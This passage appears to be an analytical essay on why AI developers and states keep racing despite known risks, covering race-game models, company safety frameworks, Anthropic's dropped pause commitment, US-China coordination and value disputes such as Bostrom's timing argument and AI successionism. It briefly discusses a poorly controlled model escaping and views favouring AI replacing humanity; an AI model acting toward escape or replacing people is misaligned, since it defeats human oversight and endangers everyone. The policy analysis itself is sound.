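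Voters could quickly make AI a higher priority if its harms affected them more directly. The Argument magazine's director of political data noted in a discussion that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, except software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. He also recalled that the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights, had polled badly, but that nobody could tell from the polls how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. Voters had told pollsters their views on abortion for decades, but many voted on the issue only after losing that protection. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that AI, too, would become a voting issue only after a crisis. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of likely voters already expected AI to become a more important political issue.

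## Why an informed company or state may still refuse

Some advocates think that explaining the danger should be enough to make the people who build AI stop, because those people want to live. These advocates argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die, including the builders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the first premise in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other advocates have supplied the rest of the argument. They think the usual struggles over money and power hardly matter, because the future depends on whether people first learn how to build a superintelligence or how to build one that shares human goals. The head of an AI company would die with everyone else in the first case, and in the second would share the same utopia as everyone else and have no further use for a fortune. On this view,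 the leaders who race are confused rather than selfish, and the whole disagreement comes from missing information.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the technology everywhere, rather than relying on persuading the companies one by one. They think a single builder who carries on would be enough to kill everyone.

### When survival is a reason to build

A leader who was certain that building AI meant death would have to accept the argument, but few leaders say they are certain. Amodei's reported estimate, for example, is 25%. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

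Suppose the head of a careful company believes there is a 25% chance of catastrophe if the company stays in the race, and a 30% chance if it drops out and leaves the field to careless rivals. Dropping out would raise their own chance of dying, so someone who cared only about survival would keep building. Soares describes this as the industry's excuse, that its leaders can't stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. He isn't sure whether that makes it moral to build, but he is sure that anyone who does must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

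Evidence could still change the result of the calculation. One more well-funded competitor may make every company hurry, and if the risk without the careful company were 20%, leaving would be the safer choice. Nobody has measured either figure. The dispute over them is factual, but it is about how companies affect one another, so a better demonstration that AI is dangerous would not settle it.

The claim that power will be worthless afterwards is also doubtful. It allows for only two outcomes, extinction or a utopia that everyone shares. But people might keep control of AI, and a few of them might use it to control everyone else. Someone who fears, as Amodei does, that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first can understand the risk of extinction and still care a great deal about who wins.

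A company also does not stop developing AI because one person in it resigns over the risk. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company answered that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and it carried on. If a chief executive resigned for the same reason, the board would probably appoint someone less worried.

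### Two games

A small example shows how evidence of danger can affect two developers who watch each other. Each chooses to pause or to race. If both pause, each later gets 60 from the shared benefits of safe AI. If only one races and the race ends well, that developer gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both race and it ends well, each gets 40, because competing uses up much of the gain. If a race ends in disaster, both get 0.

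Suppose both believe that a race has a 10% chance of ending in disaster, whether one of them runs it or both do. Their expected payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **A races** | 90, 18 | 36, 36 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing restraint whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both accepted it. If B pauses, A gets 90 by racing and 60 by pausing. If B races, A gets 36 by racing and 18 by pausing. B reasons in the same way, so both race and each gets 36.

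Now suppose new evidence convinces both that the chance of disaster is 50%:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **A races** | 50, 10 | 20, 20 |

A now prefers to pause if B pauses. The dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to be restrained. The change comes at 40%, where racing alone is worth exactly 60. Evidence of a shared danger has changed A's preference, but it hasn't produced a pause, because A still gets more by racing if it expects B to race. That remains true even at 90%, when A gets 4 by racing and 2 by pausing.

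The higher the risk, the less A needs to trust B. If the risk is 50%, A should pause only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. At 70%, a 17% chance that B will pause is enough, and at 90%, a 4% chance. More evidence of danger therefore makes agreement easier even after the game has changed, but only if both sides accept it. If A believes the risk is 50% and B still believes it is 10%, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too.

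Each side also has to know that the other is convinced, which is close to the common knowledge in Aumann's theorem. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. He said he signed because he thought it would help "establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

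Verification can partly substitute for persuasion. In the first table's example, if A noticed B breaking a joint pause and started racing in time to catch up, cheating would bring B 36 instead of 90. If A has at least a 56% chance of noticing, B does better to keep the agreement, even though B still thinks the risk is only 10%. This works only if A can respond in time, which it couldn't do if a head start of a few weeks decided the race.

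The example also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%, joining would be worth 8 to A and staying out 10, so A should pause even if B doesn't. One of the most important factual questions in the dispute is therefore whether one more developer makes a catastrophe more likely, and companies that say they must keep up have to assume an answer to it.

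The full-information test gives different results for the two games. In the assurance game, two developers who knew everything, including that the other was ready to pause, would both pause, so if they refuse, it is because they lack information. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer who knew that the other was going to pause would only be keener to race.

### Races in which everyone knows the danger

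Real developers decide how much safety to give up for speed, not just whether to race or pause. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

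A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster. When the parameter μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, e is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2. The rival would then have almost a 20% chance of success, whereas it gets nothing from losing. To prevent this, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3, so that the rival could not overtake it even with a safety level of 0. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

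Every team in this model knows how dangerous its choices are and would suffer as much as anyone. They cut corners anyway. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
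| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, even their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less to gain from taking a risk. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning that learning true information does harm. In their abstract, they state a general rule that more knowledge brings more danger. The third row is an exception, which they discuss later in the paper. When teams keep their capabilities private, only a weak team gambles, and it wins only if the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Which of these happens more often depends on e and μ.

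In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance gives a large chance of victory. If A's score exceeds B's by k, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where m is the decisiveness and e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A lead of 0.5 gives A a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6.

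Learning about a rival has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6 and reduces it when m is below 6. If luck plays a large part in AI research, or a small lead is worth little, openness about capabilities should lower the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model which suggests that hostility also matters. In it, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

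Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American planners believed they were far behind and built quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the space race was close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race.

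These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, and one of them partly contradicts it. Under the model, a state that discovers it has a large lead should relax, but the United States went from 40 missiles in 1961 to over 1,000 in 1965. Learning that the original fear was mistaken did not stop the programme once it was under way.

The models give advocates reason to be careful about the kind of evidence they publish. A demonstration of a dangerous ability also shows rivals how far ahead its developer is. An outside evaluator who confirmed that a company had kept its safety promises, without revealing what its best AI system could do, would give competitors little reason to speed up.

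### Safeguards that depend on a competitor's

Several companies' safety rules reflect the logic of these games. By October 2025, thirteen AI developers had published safety frameworks, which state what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the thirteen compared a model's risk with that of models already available elsewhere.

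OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. If another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own, but only if it had rigorously confirmed the facts and judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic could lower its safeguards in a similar case, but it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to act. Google DeepMind wrote that some of its measures would help society only if all the relevant organizations adopted similar ones. Meta's threshold applied only if a given catastrophe would not occur without the model. Microsoft's and Amazon's provisions were vaguer.

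In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. OpenAI's first framework had no such exception. Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind added theirs in the first half of 2025.

The reasoning is plausible for some kinds of misuse. If a terrorist can already get help from one model, a second company's refusal may achieve little. Williams and colleagues object that the terrorist might not know about the first model, or might do more damage with both. The reasoning is weaker for accidents. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second raises the chance that at least one escapes to about 2%. A company would also have to assess a competitor's abilities and safeguards from outside, though even its own are hard to assess.

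A comparison with asbestos shows what is odd about these clauses. Suppose a miner works at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can truthfully claim that its own precautions would not have saved him. Williams and colleagues point out that courts in some countries would still hold all five liable. If courts treated AI developers that way, each company's private stake would rise, whatever its competitors did.

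### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once went further than its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic withdrew this commitment on 24 February 2026.

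The 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will argue for the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The main reason, as in the tables, is that if a careful developer paused and others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

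In the post that announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no single company could provide some of the safeguards more capable models would need, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers. The evidence had also been less clear than the company expected. It had hoped that other companies and governments would be persuaded to act once a model reached a dangerous level of ability. Instead, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies ended.

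Missing information was part of the reason Anthropic gave up a safeguard. Its leaders already took the danger seriously, but they lacked evidence strong enough to convince everyone else. Stronger evidence might have persuaded competitors to take similar precautions, making it feasible for Anthropic to keep its own promise.

Anthropic itself weakened the case for the change by writing that the situation it feared, in which it paused and reckless rivals pulled ahead, "has not yet arisen". Giving up the promise in advance was perhaps more honest than waiting to break it. Anthropic also considered defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Still, a promise to pause alone is useful to rivals mainly as a signal that they could pause too without falling behind, and the company withdrew that signal before anyone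 had tested it.

Anthropic replaced the promise with two conditional ones. If it has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can show the same, it will delay until its own models are at least as safe as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either condition holds. In April, it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but competitors can't rely on that as they could on a commitment.

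The difference began to matter in practice on 10 November, when Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met when two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, would fit into one. Anthropic based the judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Once the threshold is met, the policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February, calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, thorough alignment tests and public risk reports with outside review, but not for a pause.

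### The statement against Anthropic

Eight days later, a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, published its own announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reported that the announcement charged Anthropic with selling self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

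The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Soares, who wants AI development to stop, signed too, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. People with such different aims can agree that a company is inconsistent, but their signatures don't show what they think it should do instead.

According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei had defended Anthropic's record against similar criticism a month earlier, in October. He pointed out, among other decisions, that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Four months is a long time in this industry, and a company that cared only about winning would not have waited. But the new policy would lead us to expect roughly that long a wait from a developer that thought it was ahead,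 so the delay is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do in a close race.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's stock-market filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, together with a claim that the business would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, fear of rivals and the prospect of profit would both lead Anthropic to act the same way, so its conduct alone can't show which motive it is acting on.

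The withdrawn promise does harm in either case. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Some have concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. In an assurance game, companies that no longer believe one another's promises will go on racing even if every one of them would rather stop.

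### Offers to slow down together

Leaders who say they can't stop alone often add that they would slow down if others did too. OpenAI made such an offer in its 2018 charter, which said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". By the logic of the race models, this is a good idea because it removes a team from the race. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

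The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down jointly. They asked only for the ability to slow down, which someone who thinks a slowdown is premature could also support.

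Two months later their employers went further. The four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These endorsements are evidence that the companies' leaders regard their situation as something like an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to endorse a general slowdown, because it would gain if the others slowed and it didn't.

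A company that makes a conditional offer also gives up nothing until someone meets the condition. The offer is more convincing when the company gives something up to help bring the condition about. Anthropic's early admission of outside evaluators is such a step, and its planned 14-day waiting period is a smaller one. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors that any pacing beyond the evaluators has to happen across the industry. Lobbying against a law that would bind every company equally would make the offer much less convincing. If the Center for AI Safety's charge about lobbying is accurate, fear of rivals explains the lobbying less well than it explains anything else on the Center's list, although a company can also oppose a bill because it thinks the bill is badly written.

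Companies can't complete such a bargain by themselves, if only because they can't bind a newcomer to it. They therefore turn to governments, which face the same problem with other states.

### The United States and China

The US government could end the race among American companies by binding all of them to the same rules. But Trump objected that the proposed slowdown would help China, while Chinese state media saw it as a way to contain China. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* describes policymakers around the world as struggling to agree on how to balance safety and innovation.

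If we take Trump's objection at face value, a verified Chinese commitment would answer it. But he also said that whoever wins AI wins, which is a different claim. In the terms of the race models, he was saying that e is close to 1, so losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. Vladimir Putin made a similar claim in 2017 when he predicted that the leader in AI would rule the world. Both claims are partly predictions, and neither is a fact about how dangerous AI is. If AI changes economies gradually and rivals copy each advance within months, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect, coming second is much less bad than either man supposed. Evidence of that could make the race less intense without persuading anyone that AI might kill them.

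Physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb feared that Germany might be building one too. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take up the subject, later told Newsweek that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail (quoted in Emery-Xu et al.). His support had rested on a factual mistake about a rival. American and Chinese officials may be making similar mistakes about each other's AI plans, and good intelligence might correct them. But it might also reveal that the two countries are closer in AI capability than either had thought, which would make matters worse in a decisive race.

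Checking a promise is harder between states than between companies. Inspectors can count missiles and find large data centres, but they may miss a better training method, which can fit in a file. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, which provides for no inspections, and then expanded its secret weapons programme. Under an AI agreement without inspections, each government would have reason to suspect the other of similar cheating, even if both complied.

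States can agree more easily when cheating would gain them little. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither could check the other's command systems, but the agreement needed little trust because handing the decision to a machine would have brought few advantages and frightened both. A government that sees AI research as the source of its future power would have more to gain by cheating on an agreement to slow it, so that agreement would need more trust.

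### What a binding agreement would leave

If governments offered an effective treaty that bound every developer, some refusals would end at once. The competitor clauses in companies' frameworks would lose their purpose, because no rival could have weaker safeguards. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pause would no longer apply. Even the sceptics in the first table, who put the risk at 10%, would sign, because they value a joint pause at 60 and a joint race at 36.

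A treaty would resolve only part of Amodei's objection to a pause. He would no longer fear rivals, but he would still disagree with Lifland about how long the research will take.

A supplier to all sides, such as Nvidia, might have no reason to sign a treaty. A treaty that removed every company's fear of falling behind would also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

A developer or a state that expects to win would also refuse. Suppose that A, in the first table, is well ahead and would get 75 rather than 40 from a joint race that ended well. At a 10% risk, the race is worth 67.5 to A, more than the 60 it would get from a joint pause, so A refuses the treaty however good the inspections are. Reassurance from its rival wouldn't help, because A isn't racing out of fear. Evidence of danger could still change A's mind. If A put the risk above 20%, the race would be worth less than 60, and A would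 do better to sign.

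## Agreeing on the odds and wanting different outcomes

Suppose two people agree on every factual question about AI. They give the same probability of catastrophe and expect the same benefits if AI goes well. Neither owns shares in an AI company or fears a rival. One could still want to go ahead with AI development and the other to stop, because they value the possible outcomes differently.

### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction

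In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out what such people should do. He supposed that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". In his model, society chooses how many years to use the AI, and any survivors then keep the living standard they have reached.

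The best choice depends on how much people gain from being richer, which economists describe with a utility function. Jones used a standard one:

u(C) = ū + C^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

C is consumption, as a multiple of today's American average. The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It also measures risk aversion, because someone who gains little from more money has little reason to gamble for it. The constant ū reflects how much people value being alive, and death counts as 0. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + ln C, which economists call log utility.

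Jones chose ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, roughly what American estimates imply. For two of the values of γ he considered, this gives:

- log utility: u = 6 + ln C
- γ = 2: u = 7 − 1/C

Both people start with a utility of 6. Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility can grow without limit. When γ is 2, utility can't rise above 7, however much consumption grows.

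Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth it brings exceeds the annual risk of extinction times the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. Under log utility that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and the total risk is 33%. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

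The two people would therefore judge the 40-year gamble very differently. It gives each of them a 67% chance of being 55 times as rich. That is worth 6.7 on average to the person with log utility, which is better than today's 6, but only 4.7 to the person whose γ is 2.

Evidence still matters to both of them. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, both would refuse to use the AI at all, including the person with log utility, who accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when the annual risk is 1%.

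#### What longer lives do to the result

Jones also modelled a single decision to adopt AI, with a one-off risk of extinction, and compared adoption with ordinary growth of 2% a year. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
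|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Cautious people value longer lives far more than unlimited wealth. Extra consumption soon matters little to them, but a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI.

Longer lives also narrow the gap between the risks that cautious and risk-tolerant people would accept. If AI only makes them richer, the most tolerant person in the table accepts 18 times as much risk as the most cautious. If AI also halves the death rate, the ratio falls to about two. A disagreement that seems to be purely about attitudes to risk could therefore shrink considerably if both people learned that AI would lengthen lives through better medicine.

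In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people see these differently, which could make them more cautious. His model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

The decision also depends on the risk aversion (γ) of whoever makes it. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion will make the decision. Neither source measures any entrepreneur's γ.

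People who disagree about going ahead with AI may still agree about spending money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, ran 10 million simulations with extinction risks between 0 and 2% and varying assumptions about how well safety spending works. Even with no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8% of GDP, though in a third of the simulations it was zero. Counting one future generation of the same size raised the average to 18%.

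### Bostrom's case for people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious academic subject, so his latest paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), surprised many readers. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom answers ban advocates' warning that everyone dies if anyone builds it by pointing out that everyone now alive will also die if nobody does, and that about 170,000 people already die every day.

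He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live later.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he supposes, medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and with it a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it lengthens the average life when:

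(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much the medicine extends life. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom also asks how long to delay launch while research makes AI safer, since few people face a choice between launching now and never launching. The table shows the delay that maximizes average life expectancy.

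| Share of the remaining risk that each year of research removes | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

An average person who waits a year has about a 2.5% chance of dying, so waiting is worthwhile only while a year of research lowers the risk from launching AI by roughly that much. If that risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its remaining value each year, people should wait nine years and then launch, even though the risk would still be about 19%.

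A difference in values can change these answers by decades. If research removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, someone who values all future years equally should launch superintelligence at once, while someone who values each year 3% less than the one before should wait 29 years, because that person gives little weight to the distant centuries that superintelligence might add.

The speed of safety research is a matter of fact, but nobody has measured it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, in which the risk of catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. A rule that puts safety research first could cut this to 8%, even if the research is rather less productive than the scenario assumes. Under the rule, customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If research is that productive,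 people with quite different values could support a fairly short delay.

Bostrom expects the most useful safety research to begin once researchers can study the finished system, so he would develop AI quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would therefore oppose many of the safeguards that advocates want today but might support one just before full deployment.

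### What people owe to future generations

Much of the criticism concerns what Bostrom left out. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) points out that Bostrom's earlier work emphasized the vast number of people who could live in the far future. In 2013, Bostrom estimated that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so by that estimate a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced the risk by only that much. From the same facts, Bostrom could recommend either haste or great patience, depending on whether he counts future people.

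In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objected that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Under the simple formula, a generation offered a 96% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of living for 1,400 years should have accepted, and almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. This is a strong objection to counting only existing people, but a weaker one to merely giving them extra weight.

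Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out what each part implies. His critics answered that the paper often states its conclusions without saying that they depend on the person-affecting view, as when it calls surgery the appropriate analogy.

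Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also want their parents to live, which favours speed. His reply is reasonable as a point about families, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue.

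Greater concern for the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones supposed that AI brought infinite consumption, giving future years more weight lowered the largest acceptable risk for someone with a γ of 2 from 7% to 3%. If AI also halved the death rate, the extra weight raised that risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too. The 91% is partly a mathematical quirk, since the value of a longer-lived future approaches infinity with so little discounting.

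Selfishness can also make a safety discovery dangerous. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors should accept larger gambles than is rational for humanity as a whole. Suppose a selfish developer will launch at any risk below 30%, and new safety methods cut the risk from 40% to 25%. The developer now launches, and humanity faces a 25% risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

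### Who gains and who loses

Two people can have the same values and still want different outcomes because their circumstances differ. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years and almost 13 years for someone who expects to live another 60. Both want to live as long as possible, and both may be reasoning correctly.

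Jones and Bostrom both conclude that poor people also have more reason to gamble on AI, because they have more to gain from higher living standards. Bostrom adds that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, it should launch advanced AI sooner.

This assumes the poor would receive a share of the gains. In Jones's model everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but the owners of an AI company might keep much of the new wealth. A poor person who expected that would have good reason to be more cautious than the owners, because they would face the same risk of death for a much smaller reward.

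### Liberty and precaution

People who agree about the risk can also disagree about who should justify themselves. From a precautionary standpoint, developers who expose everyone to danger need permission. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent. In reply to a similar objection, Bostrom said that analysing a choice doesn't settle who should make it, just as working out the odds of an operation leaves the decision to the patient.

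People who put liberty first think that anyone who wants to forbid research has to justify the ban. Bostrom lists ways a pause could do harm. For example, governments might need a powerful apparatus of control to enforce it, or a temporary halt might become permanent. He worries less about a voluntary pause by a leading developer, because it would end when a competitor caught up.

Some of this is a forecast about how governments behave, which history can inform. But two people who agreed that a ban would reduce the risk of extinction by five percentage points and raise the risk of lasting tyranny by two could still disagree about whether to impose it. A majority vote would not satisfy everyone either. A majority of healthy people could deny dying people their only chance of a cure, or a majority in favour of the gamble could risk the lives of those who voted against it.

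### Whether humans have to inherit the future

Everyone discussed so far in this section regards human extinction as a terrible loss, but some people, whom Häggström calls AI successionists, favour AI replacing humanity.

The best-known example is Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. According to Elon Musk, Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two argue late at night at a party, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page considered digital life a natural and desirable next step in evolution. Page's view is known mainly from other people's accounts like these, which are weak evidence of what he would accept today.

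The case for successors is that a mind's worth depends on what it can experience and do, not on whether it is biological. Someone who takes an impersonal view already counts people who do not yet exist, and may see no reason to leave out digital minds. Two people with impersonal views can therefore disagree completely about extinction, because one sees the loss of all future human lives while the other sees different beings living in their place. In the threshold formula, L is much smaller for the second person, so the same probability of catastrophe gives them less reason to adopt a safeguard.

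Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences. If they can't, a world containing only AI would have nobody to enjoy anything. Even conscious successors might have goals that most people would find worthless. A violent replacement would also kill eight billion people without their consent, which is wrong on most moral views however good the successors' lives might be. A successionist who accepted these points would still want many safeguards to make sure that the successors were conscious and deserved to inherit the world.

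### Whether these values can change

Several of these values rest partly on factual beliefs. Evidence that AI systems feel nothing should trouble a successionist, and evidence that medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence should trouble someone who accepts Bostrom's argument for speed. Bostrom says an effective anti-ageing therapy could make it right to wait much longer.

Experience and reflection can change values too. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how much they valued the time. Patients still alive a year later would give up even less. Someone who says at 40 that they would not want to live past 80 may feel differently at 80.

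People's concern for future generations also depends on how researchers ask about it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, found that most people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone but allows recovery. More did when prompted to think about the long-term consequences. Many people may not have considered the question, in which case argument could change their minds.

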